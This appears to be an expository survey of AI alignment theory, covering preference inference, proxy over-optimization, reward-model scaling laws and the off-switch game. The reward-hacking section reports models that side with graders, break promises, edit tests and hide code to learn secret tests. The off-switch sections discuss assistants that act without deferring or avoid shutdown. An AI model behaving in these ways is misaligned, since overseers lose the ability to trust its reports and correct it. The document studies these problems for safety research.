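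Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to wrong conclusions about what people value. With β at 1, someone who values tea 0.01 points above coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. It would take a great many observed choices to tell them apart. Excluding very small rewards does not remove the problem in general.

These are worst-case results, so a single strange reward function is enough to break a guarantee. An algorithm that favours small, simple rewards would be unlikely to infer a 9,000-point dislike of the gym. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided that the person's true reward is still among them. They advise designers to inspect learned rewards and combine them with other data.

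The results matter less to a designer who only wants to copy skilled behaviour, since any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) concerns this use of the method. An assistant needs more than such a reward, because it has to act in situations where the person has not shown it what to do.

### People who are still finding out what they like

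In a CIRL game, the person knows her reward parameter θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, the assistant decides which one she gets, and only she sees the payoff.

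Suppose a woman chooses among blends of coffee and an assistant brews them. If she already knows her favourite and asks for something else only by mistake, the assistant can brew whatever she has requested most often, and the total expected loss stays finite however many mornings they share. If she is still learning what she likes, the same rule can fail permanently. She might try a new blend that she would come to prefer, get some bad cups by chance, and go back to the familiar one. The assistant then brews the familiar blend every day, and neither of them discovers the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that a different assistant can prevent it by occasionally serving her the other blends, less and less often. The two of them will then settle on the right blend, as long as she asks most often for the one that has been best so far.

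The experiments tested assistants with simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each choice earned one point or none. The table shows how many more points in total a person earned with an assistant than alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model of her learning | Assistant assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
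| Repeats an option that paid, switches after one that did not | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Leans towards options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the assistant assumed that a learner already knew her preferences, she ended up worse off in four of the five cases. An assistant with the correct model of the learner helped everyone except the near-optimal chooser, who had little to gain. Chan and colleagues attribute her small loss to imperfect training of the assistant.

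The person who gained most from the assistant repeats an option after a reward and switches after a failure. Alone, she does badly because she keeps abandoning good options after one failure. But the assistant can tell exactly from her next request whether the last option gave a reward, so it can do the learning for her. Together they lost 3.5 points compared with always taking the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without help. Across the strategies tested, people were easier to help when their first five requests revealed more about the best option. How well they chose alone was a poor predictor of how easy they were to help.

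An assistant that is wrong about how people learn may still be useful. One trained on learners who choose the option with the best results so far also helped the next three kinds of learner in the table, by between 0.33 and 1.76 points, but one trained on the near-optimal strategy made almost everyone worse off. All these learners were programs, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how real people learn.

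In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can learn about such a person in longer tasks as well as in bandits. They first assume only that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An observer of repeated single choices can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice, but cannot reliably learn how much she likes the other options. For example, if a viewer happens to start with thrillers, her favourite genre, and never watches anything else, the observer cannot tell whether she would like comedies almost as much or find them unbearable.

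An observer can learn more if her choices settle into the noisily rational pattern. If β is 1 and she ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers are worth one point more to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who averages her choices gets closer and closer to her reward, apart from an added constant. This works because she sometimes picks a genre other than her favourite. If she always picked her favourite, her choices would show only which genre she liked best.

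### Impulses and considered choices

People may know exactly what they want and still do something else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two decision-making systems. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. *System 2* looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's own in the model. The platform wants to make users happy but observes only how long they stay.

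After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each is worth v to the user and costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. Each item also has a probability p of hooking system 1, which then moves on to the next item without giving system 2 a say. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. On average this keeps her for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost her time and give her nothing. If she visits at all,

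items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose she wants ten items on average, each worth 1.5 to her, and her time is worth 1 per item.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, visits get longer and she gets less out of them. At p = 0.9 she would lose more from a visit than she gains, so system 2 keeps her away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with zero utility. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quits.

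A visit of 14 items could also come from better content. If p is zero and she wants 14 items, she views 14 and gets a utility of 7 instead of 1. Visit length alone cannot distinguish the two cases. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with p as part of the planner.

Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose that v rises with p, as 1.5 + 0.4p. Her utility then peaks at 6 when p is 0.5, compared with 5 when nothing hooks her. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.90, where her utility is again zero. A platform that removed everything tempting would therefore leave her below her peak utility, though not as far below it as one that maximized viewing.

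The model's result depends on treating system 2 as the real user. Many people would accept that for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. System 2's long-term plans can also be wrong, for example about how much rest a person needs.

### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

Defenders of learning from people can accept all this and add assumptions or evidence. Some of the assumptions come from psychology. An experimenter who pays volunteers can assume that they want more money, study their mistakes, and build those mistakes into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Owain Evans and colleagues infer preferences and specific biases together, including a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Such methods work only to the extent that people make the same kinds of mistakes in situations where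 nobody knows what they want.

Other kinds of feedback can reveal a conflict between impulse and considered preference that viewing time hides. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content probably has both high value and high moreishness, the pull to keep consuming. A platform can also track how many people return, since longer visits from fewer people suggest content that is moreish but has little value. Suggesting a break gives the deliberate system 2 a chance to take over from the impulsive system 1, so if many users leave at the break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. Each inference depends on a theory of how the survey or break affects people, which Kleinberg and colleagues say cannot come from behavioural data alone.

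With such a theory, a platform may not have to measure utility at all. In the model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), users can lose much of their potential utility when a recommender optimizes engagement. A recommender designed with utility in mind mixes popular items with riskier ones that some users will love. If it plans far enough ahead, it comes close to the best possible utility and engagement at the same time. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses comparisons between options as well as demonstrations.

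Users can also teach the system deliberately, as the person in a CIRL game does, but an engagement-driven algorithm makes this burdensome. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn in by a favourite singer. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes when she accepts the singer and for five when she accepts calm music. If she accepts calm music whenever the service offers it, she has to turn the singer down more than three times in four before calm music becomes the better choice for the service. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

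Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. A button that only records an objection, and takes one click to use, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. The same problem arises when an engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations. Shirali points out that companies commonly train language models on the assumption that people's responses match their true interests.

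A user can also say what she wants. Suppose an assistant considers it equally likely that the woman at the buffet loves cake and that she wants fruit but gives in to temptation. Both accounts predict that she will eat cake, so watching her eat a hundred slices would not change the odds. Then she says she wishes someone would move the cake. If 2% of cake lovers and 40% of tempted people would say this (the figures are invented), the odds become 20 to 1 that she wants fruit.

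Speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. A cake lover who always says the opposite of what she wants would make the same remark. The assistant has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which in this case is safer than assuming they mostly eat what they want.

Language models make this kind of evidence much easier to use. They learn from text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may pick up many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think cannot be learned from observing choices alone. The feed-ranking system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built in 2025 already relies on language instead of clicks, using labelled posts and a questionnaire for users.

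The shared assumptions vary between cultures, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A language model trained mostly on American text may therefore explain an Indian user's choices as an American would.

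## What happens when an imperfect objective is optimized hard

An objective will contain errors whether designers write it, fit it to comparisons or infer it from behaviour. How much those errors matter depends partly on how hard a system optimizes. *Over-optimization* occurs when further gains in the proxy lower true utility. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy by exploiting its flaws, as the vacuum robot does when it dumps dirt. The theoretical results are more pessimistic than the experimental ones, mostly because the theorems describe unlimited optimization.

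### A garden with no flowers in the objective

A robot gardener looks after 100 square metres of ground. Vegetables cover a square metres, flowers cover b, and the rest is bare. The owner likes both, but each extra metre of either adds less than the one before. Her true utility is

U = √a + √b, with a + b ≤ 100

The robot's objective counts only vegetables.

| Stage | Vegetables (the proxy) | Flowers | True utility |
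|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| No bare ground left | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Half the flowers gone | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| All the flowers gone | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy and true utility rise together while there is bare ground. Once the ground is full, the robot can plant more vegetables only by digging up flowers, and the owner loses more from each swap than she gains. The best garden has 50 square metres of each and is worth 14.1.

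*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy objective mentions only J of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot optimizes the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum possible value. Otherwise the robot could still raise the proxy by reducing an omitted attribute, for example by digging up the remaining flowers to plant vegetables.

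Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers can put only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, optimization eventually leaves them worse off than when they started.

### How bad the minimum is

The garden's owner ends up better off than she began, at 10 instead of 8.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger theorem, which gives two conditions under which the final state can be arbitrarily bad. The first is *compactness*, which means that for any level of utility, the states that resources allow and that have at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has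 a low enough minimum. Given compactness, for any level of utility, there is a minimum low enough that the robot would end up below that level.

An example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows that the harm from optimizing a proxy can depend heavily on how low the omitted variable can fall. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and resource limits require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y cannot fall below 0, the robot ends with x at 4.25 and utility at 4.25. If y could fall to −10, the robot would end with x at 4.32 and utility at about −5.7. If y could fall to −100, the robot would give up another 90 units of y to gain less than 0.0001 in x, and utility would drop to about −95.7.

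Neth objects that the theorem shows only what would happen if the minimum were low enough, which it may not be. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can still do harm within such limits. Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state.

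In the garden, the best state without flowers is worth 10. A garden that starts with 20 square metres of each fails Neth's condition, and the robot improves it. A garden that starts with more than 25 square metres of each is already worth more than 10, so the robot leaves its owner worse off. Whether the same objective helps or harms the owner therefore depends on how good the garden was to begin with. Neth adds that these results concern where optimization ends, not how soon the damage begins.

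### How much information a safe objective needs

The owner could add flowers to the objective, then bees, then the view from next door. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much she would have to specify before a very capable agent could safely optimize the result. In their model, the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns how the world works, and the agent then chooses the plan that scores best. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes. The theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

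Their result is a lower bound on information, measured in bits:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I(r*; r̂) | how much information the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r* | to be calculated |
| V† | the safety threshold: an average true reward below this counts as a catastrophe | 0.5 |
| V̄ + σ̄/2 | a baseline: the average true reward from optimizing an objective unrelated to what people want, plus half its standard deviation | 0.01 |
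| p | the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this chance is highest | one in a billion |

D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − y)]

The baseline is low because a capable agent with an arbitrary objective is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues compare two humanoid robots. One moves at random, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen function of its camera images, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The threshold lies between the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective and the value of acting at random.

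With the example values, D is 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by one in a billion gives 2.33 billion bits, or about 291 megabytes. The division is needed because any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the objective has to work as a contingency plan that lists enough safe outcomes for the agent to reach one of them.

Designers could store 291 megabytes on a CD, but they would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons to collect that much information, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit. Written text can carry more. When Marklund and colleagues call the required amount of information prohibitive, they have much larger amounts in mind. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

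The formula produces such amounts only for extreme values. With the same threshold, D reaches one terabyte when the baseline is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the total only from 291 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes. The "prohibitive" conclusion depends on a nearly zero baseline, an attainability far below one in a billion, or both, and the theorem does not specify either value. The theorem also gives only the minimum information needed, so an objective that meets this minimum may still be unsafe.

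The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned it is bad to flood a house on Monday would learn nothing about flooding it on Tuesday. Human values are not independent in this way, and Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption. They group outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards between cells. The result then depends on the chance that the agent can reach a cell. They argue that this chance may be just as small as the chance of reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all.

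The bound depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently of one another. Suppose a cell contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion. If they are either all attainable or all unattainable, the bound stays at 2.33 billion bits. If their attainability is independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. A broad category such as "nobody's house floods" is probably closer to the independent case, because houses can be kept dry in many different ways.

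Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, *Goldilocks' Law*. Their baseline is the best an agent can do with no information about the world or its designer's wishes, and they limit how far optimization can move the agent from that baseline. Given any information about the true reward, however little, some combination of proxy and optimization strength does better than the baseline. The only condition is that default plans that seem equally good to the uninformed agent sometimes turn out to differ in value. The law doesn't specify the right strength of optimization or the size of the gain.

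### Objectives that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies which bad objectives can pass tests meant to catch them. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, yet it will cause the crash.

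One proof shows that in a finite world where no state is perfect, any test that tolerates an error about even one state will let some catastrophic objective through. If the world varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. An objective can match the true value function everywhere except for a spike at the worst possible state, and the spike can be so narrow that the test almost never samples it. A strong enough optimizer will still find the top of the spike and choose the worst state.

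Mentioning every attribute doesn't solve the problem either. If the robot gardener's objective is 2a + b, flowers count, but swapping a metre of flowers for a metre of vegetables always gains a point, so the robot still ends with no flowers. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states are bounded, an objective that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly can lead to any state where improving one attribute means worsening another. The harm can be no worse than the worst of those states, which in the garden is a plot full of a single kind of plant.

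These theorems show that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues make this point and describe the spiked objective as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training produces. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which might make such spikes rare, but the estimate would depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

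### Over-optimized reward models

A simple way to optimize a chatbot's answers against a reward model is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are accurate, except that a bug gives full marks to one answer in 1,000, and the answers it affects are of average quality. The figures below show the expected quality of the winning answer, in standard deviations above the mean.

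| Answers generated | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Winner's quality without the bug | Winner's quality with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 3.9 | 0.0 |

As N grows, the winner's average score keeps rising, but its true quality rises only at first and then falls back to that of a random answer.

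Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar curve in language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they could calculate true utility at every stage. They then optimized a proxy trained on the gold model's judgements. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarize it, the gold reward first rose with the square root of K and later declined. K is the *KL divergence* between the optimized policy and the starting one, the same measure of distance that RLHF penalizes. Researchers conventionally calculate it for the best of N answers as

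K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 8.2 for 10,000.

The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

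σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this ceiling and may exploit errors in the proxy. The logarithm grows very slowly, so with p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. To support twice the distance K, a company must roughly square its number of comparisons.

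Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by having a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used each proxy to choose among as many as 8,192 answers to new prompts. The best gold reward each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M, although plain log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well. The test used a model in place of people and selected from finished answers without training a new policy, so it does not show whether human preferences and full reinforcement learning follow the same rule.

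### Models that aim to please the grader

In the experiments with gold models, optimization finds errors in a fixed scorer. Reinforcement learning can also change what a model tries to do. During training, a program called a *grader* scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows their intentions behaves the same as one that does whatever it thinks will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition *reward-seeking* and presents a way to tell the two apart.

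Researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, numbering in the thousands. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then writes code with the quotation marks its grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

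Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The balance among those three changed much less.

In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

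| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version is more honest than the earlier one when it believes the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested it only in that case would conclude that training had improved it.

Training on flawed graders strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the shift in coding style towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

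The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a model that shows no effect may not have absorbed the documents. Differences in how convincing the documents are could favour one authority over another, but they can't explain why the same documents had more effect on later versions. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions were better at absorbing documents, and concluded that this did not account for the change.

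Reward-seeking is hard to remove with more of the same training, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one with the intended goal. Some recent models still cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by the non-profit METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

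### Why many proxies still do well

Most useful proxies are never optimized hard enough to fail. The robot gardener improves the garden until the bare ground runs out, and a company that picks the best of 100 answers loses little to the bug. After RLHF, raters preferred a small model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even though the small model's reward model was surely wrong about many things. Marklund and colleagues accept that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix each flaw once they find it.

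Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an objective that omits some attributes can still reliably improve outcomes near the current state, if the objective includes the attributes that matter most there and the robot doesn't waste resources. Even unlimited optimization doesn't have to cause harm. If a measure equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the measure is a gain in true quality, however strong the selection.

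However, success at the levels of optimization tested so far is weak evidence of success at higher levels. With 10 answers, the winner's quality in the table is 1.5 with or without the bug, so a company that tested at that level would see no sign of the bug. More capable systems search more widely and may find the flaw before anyone has a reason to look for it.

### What the remedies cost

A designer can keep a system close to a policy that people already trust, as RLHF does with its penalty on K, but this limits how much the system can improve. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the largest possible gain requires four times the distance from the starting policy. Marklund and colleagues point out that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing what people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. A policy that stays close to familiar behaviour is less likely to do that.

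A small K does not guarantee safety either, because it limits the average departure from the trusted policy but not the size of each departure. Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million tries. A policy with a K of only 1.06 can cause it one time in ten. *Quantilizers*, which Cross and colleagues recommend considering, give firmer protection. A quantilizer uses the proxy to rank the actions a trusted policy would take, then picks at random from, say, the top 1%. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so the disaster happens at most once in 10,000 tries. The drawback is that the system passes up the best action most of the time.

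Stopping early avoids over-optimization if someone knows when to stop. The proxy score can't be used to decide this, because it keeps rising even after the results get worse. The garden's owner has to look at the flowers, and a company has to pay for fresh human judgements of its model's answers. Researchers can read the right stopping point off a graph in experiments with a gold model, but nobody has such a model of what people want.

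The robot could also leave unchanged everything its objective omits. It would then plant the bare ground and stop, and the garden would be worth 13.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this prevents over-optimization in their model, but consider it difficult in practice because the robot would have to protect a large and unknown set of things.

Their other remedy is to update the objective during use. When the garden has 80 square metres of vegetables and 20 of flowers, an extra square metre of flowers is worth twice as much to the owner as an extra one of vegetables, so she can tell the robot to count only flowers for a while. If she checks after every 10 square metres of replanting, she can stop it at 50 of each, which is the best possible garden. If it replants 60 before she looks, she finds 20 of vegetables and 80 of flowers, and the garden is still worth 13.4. The remedy works only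 if people can respond before the robot has changed too much, which becomes harder as machines get faster.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round improves performance less than the last.

Marklund and colleagues' bound assumes that the designer supplies all the information in advance, so it does not apply to an objective that keeps changing. They suggest that an agent could instead learn from feedback while it works, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer from its surroundings what people want. This is close to what an assistance game is meant to achieve. They leave open whether such learning would avert catastrophe. Such learning would also require that the machine not hinder the person trying to change its objective, a condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note for their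 own remedy.

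## Whether uncertainty about the objective makes a machine accept correction

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist correction, because it can rarely achieve that objective once someone has switched it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and this reason exists even if nobody gave the machine an instinct to survive. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell thinks that a machine that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off.

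### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned Russell's claim into a theorem. In the game, an assistant is considering an action worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act without consulting the person, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also *defer* by announcing the action and waiting for the person either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the assistant off, which yields 0. As in any CIRL game, both players receive the same payoff.

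Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant defers to someone who knows U and always chooses correctly, she approves the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

On average, deferring yields 6 more than acting, because she prevents harm, and 7 more than switching off, because she allows beneficial actions. Neither difference can be negative, so deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than acting or switching off. The theorem states that deferring is strictly better if the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, however small either probability is.

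The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If a lightning strike had an even chance of shutting the assistant down while it waited, waiting would halve the value of acting, from 1 to 0.5. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a fixed utility function so that a machine would accept shutdown. At best, this left the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

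### Human error and machine certainty

If the person errs with probability e, she sometimes stops the good action and sometimes approves the bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring beats acting only when 7 − 13e exceeds 1, so e must be below 6/13, or about 46%. An assistant this unsure should therefore defer to almost anyone who is right more than half the time.

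The table shows how the result changes as the assistant becomes more certain that the action is good, with the payoffs held at +10 and −20.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
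| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The gain from deferring shrinks in proportion to the assistant's doubt, and the rate of human error at which deferring still helps shrinks roughly in proportion too. An assistant that is 99.9% sure its action is good does better by not asking if its owner stops a good action or approves a bad one once in 400 times. An assistant that is certain gains nothing by asking, even if its owner never makes a mistake.

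Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give the exact boundary for a common model of belief. The assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person is noisily rational, with a larger β meaning a more reliable person. The assistant defers when

|μ| ≤ βσ²/2

When β is 1 and the expected value is 10, the assistant defers only if the standard deviation is at least about 4.5. If more evidence halves the standard deviation without changing the expected value, the assistant stops deferring and acts. If the expected value were −10 instead, it would switch itself off without asking.

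Agrawal and colleagues also show that assistants that would each defer alone may not defer as a group. Such a group will defer if the value of its members' actions together is the sum of their separate values, but it may not if the actions affect one another's value.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about beliefs and mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues replaced the assumed belief with a model that learns a person's utility, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto, from her comparisons. They also found that the assistant leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

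A machine should defer less in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make an assistant safe simply by making it doubt everything. In the researchers' simulation of the game, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but achieve less, and its performance fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

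### Signals that mislead

The theorem says nothing about how often a real assistant would meet its conditions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines them with a version of an example from Russell's book. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob's belief about the value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to an Alice whose answers are always right is worth 40.5, because the 10% of cases in which she would refuse are mild ones. If her answer misleads with probability ε, deferring is worth

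40.5 − 41ε

and Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, to Rob or to herself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If gathering evidence takes no time, money or effort, someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing. Neth points out that deferring, unlike looking at evidence, also hands over the decision. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing Alice's answer and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Rob therefore has no reason to avoid listening to her, but this doesn't help if it then ignores what she says.

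Some machines might not value information. Good's result assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to worst cases, and such an assistant sometimes does better by its own standard if it avoids evidence that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, so a realistic assistant would only approximate it and might allow for its own mistakes.

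Rob estimates from its prior, its belief before any evidence about Alice, that it loses very little by skipping the question. One could argue that an assistant which asks whenever the stakes are high is good enough, but this depends on the prior being right. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to specify. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If its prior makes it confident that people won't mind, it may go ahead without asking.

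### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note as a limitation that the person's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U in their game. Suppose the assistant in the worked case could find out by other means whether the action was good. It would then expect 7 without asking anyone, which is as much as it would expect from deferring to a perfect judge and more than from deferring to a person who errs.

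Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed this into an objection to the whole approach, which he calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. Uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to defer only while it can still learn from people. After that, it averages over the objectives it still considers possible and acts, as Russell accepts it should. An assistant that can foresee reaching this point may have a reason to avoid being switched off before then. If it ends up with the wrong objective, its uncertainty will only have delayed a conflict with the people trying to correct it.

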